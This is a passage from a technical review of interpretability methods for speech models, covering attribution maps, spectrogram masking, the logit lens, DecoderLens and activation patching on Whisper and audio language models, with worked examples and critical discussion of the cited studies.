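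The nine runs made too few mistakes on gender to provide much evidence about whether they use the same cues. With 99.9 percent accuracy on about 2,400 test recordings, each run got only two or three wrong. On recordings that at least one run got wrong, chance-corrected agreement between the runs' answers was 0.36 for gender, compared with 0.68 for speakers. The lower agreement could mean that the runs use somewhat different cues for gender.

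The assumption is more plausible here than for the networks Apicella and colleagues trained, because all nine runs start from the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and keep its convolutional layers unchanged. The intent classification results also support it, since the runs could hardly agree so well on which words are important if they relied on different ones.

### Locating a known sound

Validity is easier to test when the researchers know where the evidence is. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to detect the word "little" from wav2vec 2.0 activations. They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments, masked about 3,000 combinations of them and estimated each segment's importance from the results. They scored these estimates by the probability that a segment inside the word ranks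 above one outside it.

For 50 correctly classified recordings, the average was almost 1 with every method, including a variant of LIME. LIME therefore does not fail on all speech, despite its poor reliability in the Tilburg study. The segments here were ten times longer than in that study, and the task depended on one word, a kind of task for which perturbing whole words also worked in Tilburg. *TRACE* (2026) uses a similar test for language models that answer questions about audio, measuring the share of the total attribution that falls within the sound the question is about.

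When researchers do not know where the evidence is, they often mask the highest-scoring parts and measure how much the output changes. A large change suggests that those parts mattered. Bolaños and colleagues found that this test can be misleading. For a network that counts kick drum sounds, the attribution method Kernel SHAP ranked first on this test but last when methods were compared against the true positions of the sounds.

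They also tried using attribution to find faults in a classifier. They added coughs to the recordings labelled "happy" in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, and trained an emotion classifier on the altered collection. On test recordings with coughs, its score for separating "happy" from the other emotions rose from 0.76 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They could then use the attribution scores to show that the classifier relied on the coughs. But finding one short added sound is easier than explaining a judgment based on the speaker's voice.

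*Listening with Attention* (2026) warns that masking can break the continuity of a speech signal. A network may then react to a sudden silence in the middle of a word as well as to the missing sound.

### Separate scores for words and voice

People can express emotion through both what they say and how they say it, and an ordinary attribution score for a frame does not distinguish the two. Mohebbi and colleagues addressed this with the method described earlier, which splits each frame's activations into a textual vector for transcription and an acoustic vector for another task.

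An information bottleneck limits what each vector can keep. For each number in the new vector, a small network computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from the activations $h$, then adds random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = \mu(h) + \sigma(h)\,\varepsilon$$

In the usual form of the method, the penalty for each number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A number that carries no information can have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, which incurs no penalty. To convey information, the network has to move the mean or reduce the spread. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 3.8.

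Without the penalty, a probe could identify the speaker from the textual vector of the base wav2vec 2.0 with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 7 percent with the penalty and about 4 percent by chance. When Mohebbi and colleagues trained both vectors at the same time instead of in two stages, this model's textual vector became useless for transcription.

The researchers used 4,064 IEMOCAP recordings labelled angry, happy, neutral or sad. The two vectors together identified the emotion with 59 to 66 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 percent. The acoustic vector for emotion contained no transcribable text, but it retained some information about the speaker. Probes identified the right person out of 24 in 17 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the speech model. This is much lower than with the original activations, but still too high to guarantee privacy, one of the uses the researchers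 propose.

Separating the vectors also shows what fine-tuning changes. In the last layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for speech recognition, the acoustic vector contributed much less to recognising emotion, and the textual vector contributed more. A single probe on the original activations would mix these two effects.

To find important frames, Mohebbi and colleagues used the weights that the emotion classifier gives to the textual and acoustic vectors of each frame. They checked whether high weights coincide with peaks and valleys in loudness or pitch, and with words that express a positive or negative sentiment. For comparison, they applied integrated gradients to a classifier trained on the original activations. Higher numbers mean a closer match:

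| Scores | Loudness | Pitch | Sentiment words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual weights | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acoustic weights | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The numbers are best compared within a column, because loudness peaks and sentiment words are not equally common. The acoustic weights match loudness and pitch best, and the textual weights match sentiment words best. The textual weights also match loudness to some extent, which the researchers attribute to speakers emphasising emotional words.

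This is evidence that the scores are plausible, since they fall where a person would look for emotion, but it does not show that changing those frames would change the answer. The comparison with integrated gradients also involves two different classifiers, so the better match may partly reflect differences in what they use. Because of context mixing, a high weight at one frame may reflect sound from elsewhere in the recording.

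### Masking patches of a spectrogram

The methods so far score moments in time, but a speech sound also has a characteristic pattern of frequencies. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) scores both time and frequency for models that write text one piece at a time. An image-processing algorithm groups neighbouring points of a spectrogram with similar energy into patches, 400 to 600 per second of audio. The method then masks a new random half of the patches 20,000 times and measures how much the model's prediction of the next piece of text changes.

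The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next pieces instead of just the one the model wrote. The score of a point in the spectrogram is the average change over the runs in which it was masked:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i (1 - M_i)}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the change in run $i$ and $M_i$ is 0 if the point was masked and 1 otherwise. If a point was masked in three runs, with changes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its score is 0.4. The method separately masks the text written so far by setting its vectors to zero, an idea taken from value zeroing.

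To test the scores, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring points in steps of 5 percent and measured the word error rate. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for English speech recognition. A larger area is better, because errors should increase quickly if the deleted points were important.

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Masking single points | 71.4 |
| SPES | 92.5 |
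| SPES with a regular grid instead of patches | 90.7 |
| SPES using only the probability of the written piece | 87.4 |

Both design choices help, but the measure of change matters more than the shape of the patches. However, the deletion test may favour SPES because the test replaces points with the same neutral value that SPES uses to compute its scores. It is also the type of test that Bolaños and colleagues found unreliable for ranking methods.

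Phonetics provides a more independent check. In recordings of "so", the scores were high at frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where /s/ has much of its energy. In recordings of "no", they peaked around 300 hertz, as expected for /n/. The two words share a vowel, and the scores for both had peaks at about 500 and 1,200 hertz. *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to vowels, plosives and fricatives, and found that a recogniser relied on the full duration of vowels.

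The scores for earlier text were plausible too. A question mark often depended on the word "what", and a closing bracket on the opening one. For punctuation in general, the spectrogram scores were scattered, which makes sense because punctuation isn't pronounced.

### Why one word rather than another

An attribution map for a whole word can obscure the choice a researcher wants to explain. For example, a model translating "I was curious" into Italian must choose between the feminine "curiosa" and the masculine "curioso". The sound of "curious" is essential for either translation, but the choice between them may depend on the speaker's voice.

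Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to explain such choices. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of the word the model wrote and $p(f)$ that of the alternative, with $\tilde p$ for the same probabilities after masking. A common score from text research is the difference

$$S_{\text{diff}} = \big(p(t) - \tilde p(t)\big) - \big(p(f) - \tilde p(f)\big)$$

They replaced it with a relative score, based on the written word's share $q$ of the two probabilities:

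$$S_{\text{rel}} = q - \tilde q, \qquad q = \frac{p(t)}{p(t) + p(f)}$$

where $\tilde q$ is the same share after masking.

Suppose the model strongly prefers "curiosa", and masking has the following effects:

| Input | p("curiosa") | p("curioso") | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.8 | 0.001 | – | – |
| "Curious" masked | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cue in the voice masked | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

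The difference score is higher for the word "curious", even though masking that word does not change the ratio between the two forms. The relative score is higher for the voice.

The same problem appeared in English-to-French translation. Maps based on the difference score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps that ignore the alternative, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. When Conti and colleagues used the difference score to choose which 2 percent of the spectrogram to delete, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20 percent of cases. When they used the relative score, the model still produced one of the two forms in more than 30 percent of cases after they deleted 20 percent of the spectrogram.

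Deleting the top 5 percent by relative score changed over 70 percent of the remaining feminine forms to masculine. The rate of change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30 percent. The model may default to the masculine when it has no clear evidence. If so, a change from feminine to masculine shows that the deleted regions contained evidence for the feminine, but a masculine form may not depend on any evidence that could be deleted.

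A model that relies on the voice could give worse translations to people whose voices do not match typical expectations for their gender. Conti and colleagues suggest also using the method on homophones such as "livre" and "livres", where it could show whether the choice of spelling depends on the article or on a slight difference in the noun itself.

### Cross-attention as a cheaper substitute

Perturbation methods need a lot of computation. Papi and colleagues' smallest model transcribed about three hours of English speech in 2.5 minutes, but explaining the transcriptions with SPES took about 27 hours. Cross-attention weights are available as soon as the model has produced the text, so they would be a convenient substitute if they gave similar results.

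In that model, no single attention head correlated with the SPES scores above 0.52, but averaging the heads in the last layer raised the correlation to 0.59. The earlier statement that cross-attention captures about half of what matters in the input comes from reading such correlations as percentages. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, is only about a quarter to two fifths.

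SPES only estimates what matters, so a mismatch does not prove that cross-attention is wrong. The deletion test compares the two more directly. Cross-attention scored 41.2, and SPES scored 52.9 when reduced to one score per time step. With separate scores for each frequency, SPES reached 91.3. Cross-attention cannot score frequencies separately because its weights apply to whole time steps. The Tilburg reliability study does not show whether scores for individual frequencies would agree better between runs.

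## Text-model methods applied to speech recognisers and audio language models

Attribution scores link parts of a recording to the output but do not show most of what happens in between. Researchers who study text models also look inside the network, either by reading a layer's activations as words or by replacing some activations to see how the answer changes. Several groups have recently tried both methods on speech recognisers and audio language models, which are large text models extended to accept sound. Of the experiments below, only DecoderLens has a co-author from Tilburg.

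### The logit lens

Suppose someone says "The capital of the United Kingdom is" to an audio language model, and the model continues with "London". To choose this word, it multiplies the last layer's activation vector at the last position by an output matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, applies this final step to earlier layers:

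$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, and Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output matrix.

Suppose a vocabulary has three entries, with the rows (0, 1) for "London", (1, 0) for "Paris" and (−1, 0.5) for a unit of speech. If the rescaled vector in a middle layer is (1, 2), the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The lens would give "London" for that layer. The lens can work on middle layers because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vectors in those layers already have much in common with the final one.

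Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, used this spoken sentence as an example. The models they studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem receive speech as a sequence of HuBERT cluster labels. Many training sequences switch between these speech units and written words mid-sentence, but the models never have to transcribe anything. In a version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the lens gave speech units the most probability in the first two layers, written words up to about layer 25, and speech units again in the last few. In the middle layers, it showed the words being spoken and also "London", which the speaker had not said.

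A spoken word covers several units and may be readable at only a few of them. Sternberg and colleagues therefore aligned the words with the audio and counted a word as found if it was among the ten most probable entries at any of its positions in any layer. With the lens, they found 62 percent of the words in 282 short synthesised prompts and 72 percent in natural recordings. This rule gives each word many chances to be counted, but other words of similar frequency scored much lower under the same rule.

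Some words took shape gradually. The lens read "kingdom" as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack" before the speaker had finished them.

The effect depends on training. In versions of the model that the researchers trained themselves, the lens found 49 percent of words when training started from a trained text model and a third of the training material mixed speech and text. Without mixed sequences, or with random starting weights, it found less than 6 percent. Across models, the share of words found correlated at 0.70 with how often the model preferred a true spoken statement to a false one. Pretraining on text could have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that a model needs this internal transcription to recall facts.

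The lens can also track properties of the sound if the vocabulary has words for them. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three audio language models recordings followed by text such as "The speaker's gender is", and checked in each layer whether the correct label was more probable than the others. When a model answered wrongly, the correct label was often the most probable in the middle layers but lost that position later. The later drop was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the recordings by the last layer's answer, but the result in the middle layers is informative.

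They then added the vector from a layer with good information to the vector five layers later. With the best setting, this improved the model DeSTA2's recognition of animal sounds by a relative 16.3 percent. That was only about three percentage points, because DeSTA2 had recognised fewer than one animal in five.

### Using the decoder as a lens

The logit lens does not work on Whisper's encoder, whose vectors never pass through the output matrix. They enter the decoder through cross-attention instead. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore use the entire decoder as the lens. The method, developed in Amsterdam, Tilburg and Groningen, stops the encoder at layer $i$, applies the usual final normalisation $f$ and lets the decoder write text from the result:

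$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x)_i)\big)$$

It requires no forced alignment, because the decoder already turns many frames into one word through cross-attention.

Langedijk and colleagues applied it to 100 sentences in each of nine languages. One English speaker said "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The medium-sized Whisper, whose encoder has 24 layers, produced the following:

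| Encoder layer | Text from the decoder |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | None |
| 9 | "tornado" |
| 14 | "tony i am glad you are here" |
| 15–19 | Correct except for "not news" instead of "not in use" |
| 20 | Correct except for "not used" |
| 21–24 | Correct |

Most sentences went through similar stages. "News" and "in use" sound much alike, so the correction probably depends on context. It happens at about the depth where the French homophone study, which examined the same encoder, found a jump in information about singular and plural. One sentence is weak evidence, but both results suggest that this encoder uses context in its later layers.

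A layer may contain speech information even when the decoder outputs nothing from it, because the decoder has only learned to use vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. Fluent output can also be misleading. In a model that Langedijk and colleagues trained on logic problems, the decoder produced well-formed answers even from random noise.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues at aiOla Research (2025) used the same procedure in *Beyond Transcription*, calling it Encoder Lens. They compared the large Whisper model with Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model that they describe as having the same encoder with frozen weights. With Whisper's decoder, the text became correct only in the last two of 32 layers, and several layers before those often produced endless repetitions. With Qwen2-Audio's decoder, the last five layers gave accurate transcriptions.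 For 390 of 400 recordings in three languages, at least one earlier layer gave "Kids are talking by the door", probably a memorised sentence from a dataset of acted emotions. If the encoders are identical, the layer at which speech becomes readable depends on the decoder as well as the encoder.

### Activation patching on a spoken question

A lens shows what can be read from a layer. Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the answer, and takes three runs:

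1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of the United Kingdom is", and the researcher stores its activations. Suppose "London" has a probability of 0.8.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher removes or disturbs "United Kingdom", and the probability falls to 0.1.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but restores one stored activation, such as the vector at the end of "Kingdom" in layer 8. Suppose the probability rises to 0.45.

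The indirect effect is the rise from 0.1 to 0.45, or 0.35. The recovery rate divides it by the total loss:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.35}{0.7} = 0.5$$

Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where restoring an activation helps. Pouw and colleagues used a related procedure to study how a following /p/ leads a speech recogniser to transcribe "thim" as "thin".

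With text, a researcher can disturb only the entries for "United Kingdom" or replace them with another name of the same length. With a recording, the researcher first has to find where the name begins and ends. A different name may take more or less time to say, which shifts all the later frames, and audio has no obvious equivalent of a blank.

### Repetition loops and "white lice"

Whisper sometimes writes the same phrase hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause this. They then changed one decoder component at a time, either replacing its output with its output for a normal recording or setting it to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76 percent of the loops, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13 percent. Changing a single attention head in layer 18 stopped 78 percent. Changes to self-attention and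 the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect.

This is a clear success for a method from text research. The method didn't need word boundaries because the researchers intervened on whole components of the decoder. But the percentages only measure how many loops stopped, and a transcript without loops can still be wrong.

Their second experiment concerns words that are unlikely in context. They synthesised 700 sentences with phrases such as "white lice", where "white rice" would be more plausible. Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then mixed in activations recorded while the model processed white noise. Doing this in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors, and doing it in the decoder restored it in 126. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 171 and 147 of 251.

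Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also contains expectations about meaning, which can override the sound. The result is compatible with that, but the model may have assigned "lice" and "rice" nearly equal probability, in which case many kinds of disturbance could change which word it outputs. Ruling this out would require measuring how often the same noise turns correctly transcribed words into wrong ones.

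They also trained probes to tell which of two categories, such as fruits and clothing, a spoken word belonged to. On the encoder's last layer, the probes averaged 85.6 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. Country names were the easiest category, perhaps because of endings such as "-ia" and "-land". Testing probes on an untrained encoder would help show how much of the accuracy comes from such regularities in sound.

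### Replacing the recording with silence

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026), from National Taiwan University and Carnegie Mellon University, examines where information from sound enters the processing of text in five audio language models. It uses recordings for which the animal, emotion, language or speaker's gender is known, and pairs each with a written question, a list of possible answers and an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is".

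For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the recording with silence of the same length to keep the number of audio positions the same. They then restored the activations of all text positions in one layer. Because the audio positions still contained silence, the model could recover its original answer only if information from the sound had already reached the text positions by that layer.

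| Models | Recovery across the layers |
|---|---|
| DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5 | Gradual rise, mostly level after layer 15 |
| Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio | Near zero at first, then a sharp rise somewhere from layer 18 onward |
| Voxtral | Earlier rise than in the others, especially for emotion and gender |

When Chen and colleagues restored one text position at a time, the last one had the greatest effect in every model. They describe it as a bottleneck where the model retrieves information from the audio. Part of this result is unavoidable, because the model computes its answer from the last position's final vector, so restoring that vector must restore the answer. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence. They prevented the last position from attending to the audio, and accuracy usually dropped notably, so the earlier text positions had not collected all the information needed.

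Chen and colleagues also found smaller effects at the listed answer options, such as animal names in the Qwen models. Processing an option may therefore cause a model to retrieve matching information from the sound.

The researchers treat silence as a neutral input that contains no information about the property being studied. But silence removes the speaker as well as the speaker's gender, so a restored activation could help partly by indicating that there is a voice at all. Swapping activations between a man's and a woman's recording of the same sentence would isolate gender better.

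Patching more activations does not necessarily give a clearer result either. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines how audio language models use prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, and patches activations for contrasts such as question and statement. At the answer position in a late layer, reversing the direction of the swap consistently reversed the shift in the output. Patching the first layer had almost no effect, and patching all positions sometimes shifted the output the wrong way.

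### Recalling facts from speech

In text models, patching has shown that recalling a fact depends strongly on the positions of its subject, such as "United Kingdom", and particularly on feed-forward networks in the middle layers. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds for speech. The team, based mainly at Swedish universities, used SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 further trained on text and HuBERT units.

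They took factual statements from an existing text dataset, synthesised them as speech and kept those that SpiritLM could complete. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's vectors. For speech, this required forced alignment to find the subject's units. They also used the alignment to combine the effects of all speech units corresponding to each text token, so that the speech and text maps had the same positions.

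SpiritLM gave nearly the same map as the original Llama 2 when the statements were written. The effects were much weaker and more spread out for spoken statements, though some effect remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over only partially.

The method could explain part of the difference. A spoken name covers many units, and restoring one leaves the noise in its neighbours. The study also reports the indirect effect rather than the recovery rate. If the clean probability of the answer is 0.8 for text and 0.2 for speech, and noise lowers both to 0.1, the largest possible indirect effects are 0.7 and 0.1. A model that is less certain about spoken statements would score lower even if it recalled facts in the same way. Restoring the whole name at once and reporting recovery rates would address both problems. Modica and colleagues acknowledge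 that they cannot rule out the noise or the mapping between speech and text units as the cause.

### When text and audio disagree

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology gave models a recording and a text that contradicted each other. For example, the recording might say that closed stations appear in normal font, while the text says that open stations do. The model then had to choose between "open" and "closed". They tested Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which is built on Llama 3.1.

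Ultravox followed the text in 56 to 66 percent of cases, whether the text or the audio came last. Qwen2-Audio followed it in about 70 percent when the text came last, but in only 47 to 50 percent when the audio did. The preference for text is therefore less general than the study's summary suggests.

To find the components responsible for each kind of input, Cho and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in the crucial fact. They estimated the effect of patching each attention head and feed-forward neuron from gradients, because testing every component separately would have taken too long. This gave them a "text circuit" and an "audio circuit" for each model. They then switched off one circuit at a time, by replacing its activations with averages. The table shows the share of answers that followed the audio when the conflict concerned an adjective:

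| Model | Unchanged | Text circuit off | Audio circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Ultravox | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. Their experiment shows that information from the audio survives when the audio and text conflict. But switching off the text circuit also removes the evidence for the text's answer, so a model that must choose between two answers would tend to give the audio's answer even if it weighed two independent sources without suppressing either.

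They also copied the activations at the audio positions from later layers into earlier ones, leaving both circuits in place. On average across eight languages and four kinds of conflict, this raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. The best layers to copy between varied by language and prompt.

The patching studies deal with the continuous recording in different ways:

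| Study | Replacement or disturbance | Treatment of many frames per word |
|---|---|---|
| Glazer and colleagues | White noise, a normal recording or zeros | Change whole components |
| Chen and colleagues | Silence | Restore only text positions |
| Modica and colleagues | Noise on the subject's units | Align the units with text |
| Cho and colleagues | A sentence with the opposite fact | Treat the audio as one span when copying activations |

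Only Modica and colleagues trace the effects of individual words in the recording. The other approaches avoid alignment errors but cannot show which part of the recording matters.

### Do audio language models work like transcription systems?

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), an independent study, compared audio language models with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the recording and a text model answers. Three of the five pipelines used the same text model as one of the audio models, and the other two used Qwen2.5 instead. On news topics, Ultravox and the pipeline that shared its text model nearly always agreed, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. The logit lens also revealed part of the transcript inside Ultravox. In the last layer tested, 34 percent of the decoded tokens were in the transcript, compared with a peak of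 23 percent in Qwen2-Audio.

Billa then removed the directions in the activations that best predicted the first word of the transcript. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while removing random directions did far less damage on tasks that can be solved from the transcript alone. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because accuracy that low suggests that the intervention also damaged the model's ability to write an answer. One task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, and a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess correctly about half the time.

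In a more informative test, Billa gave the words read from Ultravox's activations with the lens to a separate copy of Ultravox's text model. The copy's answers agreed closely with Ultravox's on news topics but hardly at all on positive and negative sentiment. A few recognisable words can reveal a topic, but sentiment may depend on a word such as "not" that the lens misses.

### Speech or text as the starting point

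Chrupała (2023), in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*, argues that researchers should treat speech as the primary form of language and writing as derived from it. He includes sign languages in "speech". Children learn to talk with little or no explicit teaching, but need hundreds of hours of instruction to read and write. Many languages have no standard written form. Yet since 2010, fewer than 6 percent of papers in the main archive of language processing research have mentioned speech or audio in their titles.

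Chrupała's second argument is that writing leaves out pitch, loudness and timing, as well as most information about the speaker's identity and emotions. It also usually omits hesitations and false starts, and ordinary written texts have no equivalent of conversational turn-taking. Findings about written language may therefore not apply to spoken language. He considers it highly questionable to use models trained only on text to study how children acquire language, a criticism that also applies to Imaginet.

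There are strong practical reasons to work with text, and Chrupała describes many of them himself. Words are easy to find in text, but finding them in speech is still an unsolved problem. In a 2021 competition for models that learn from raw speech, text models did better at recognising words, judging grammar and matching human ratings of word similarity, often by a wide margin. Chrupała objects that these tests would hardly reward a model for representing pitch, tempo or the speaker.

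Billa's comparison included recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series "Friends", a task where such information should help. Direct access to the sound gave no clear advantage. A pipeline that passed only a transcript to a text model reached 51.8 percent accuracy, while the three open audio language models reached 30.2 to 43.6 percent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 51.9. The pipeline's text model differed from those in the audio models, which may explain part of the gap.

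Probes could still predict loudness and, less accurately, pitch from the activations of the last layer tested in Ultravox. Removing the corresponding directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotions by only three percentage points, so the model apparently made little use of them. Billa suggests training models on recordings with the same words but different prosody, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading, so that the transcript alone cannot give the answer.

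Chrupała's argument also suggests a limit of the lenses. They express activations in the model's written vocabulary, which works for words like "London" and labels like "happy" but has no entry for a particular rise in pitch. Researchers can test for that rise directly with a probe or regression trained on acoustic measurements.
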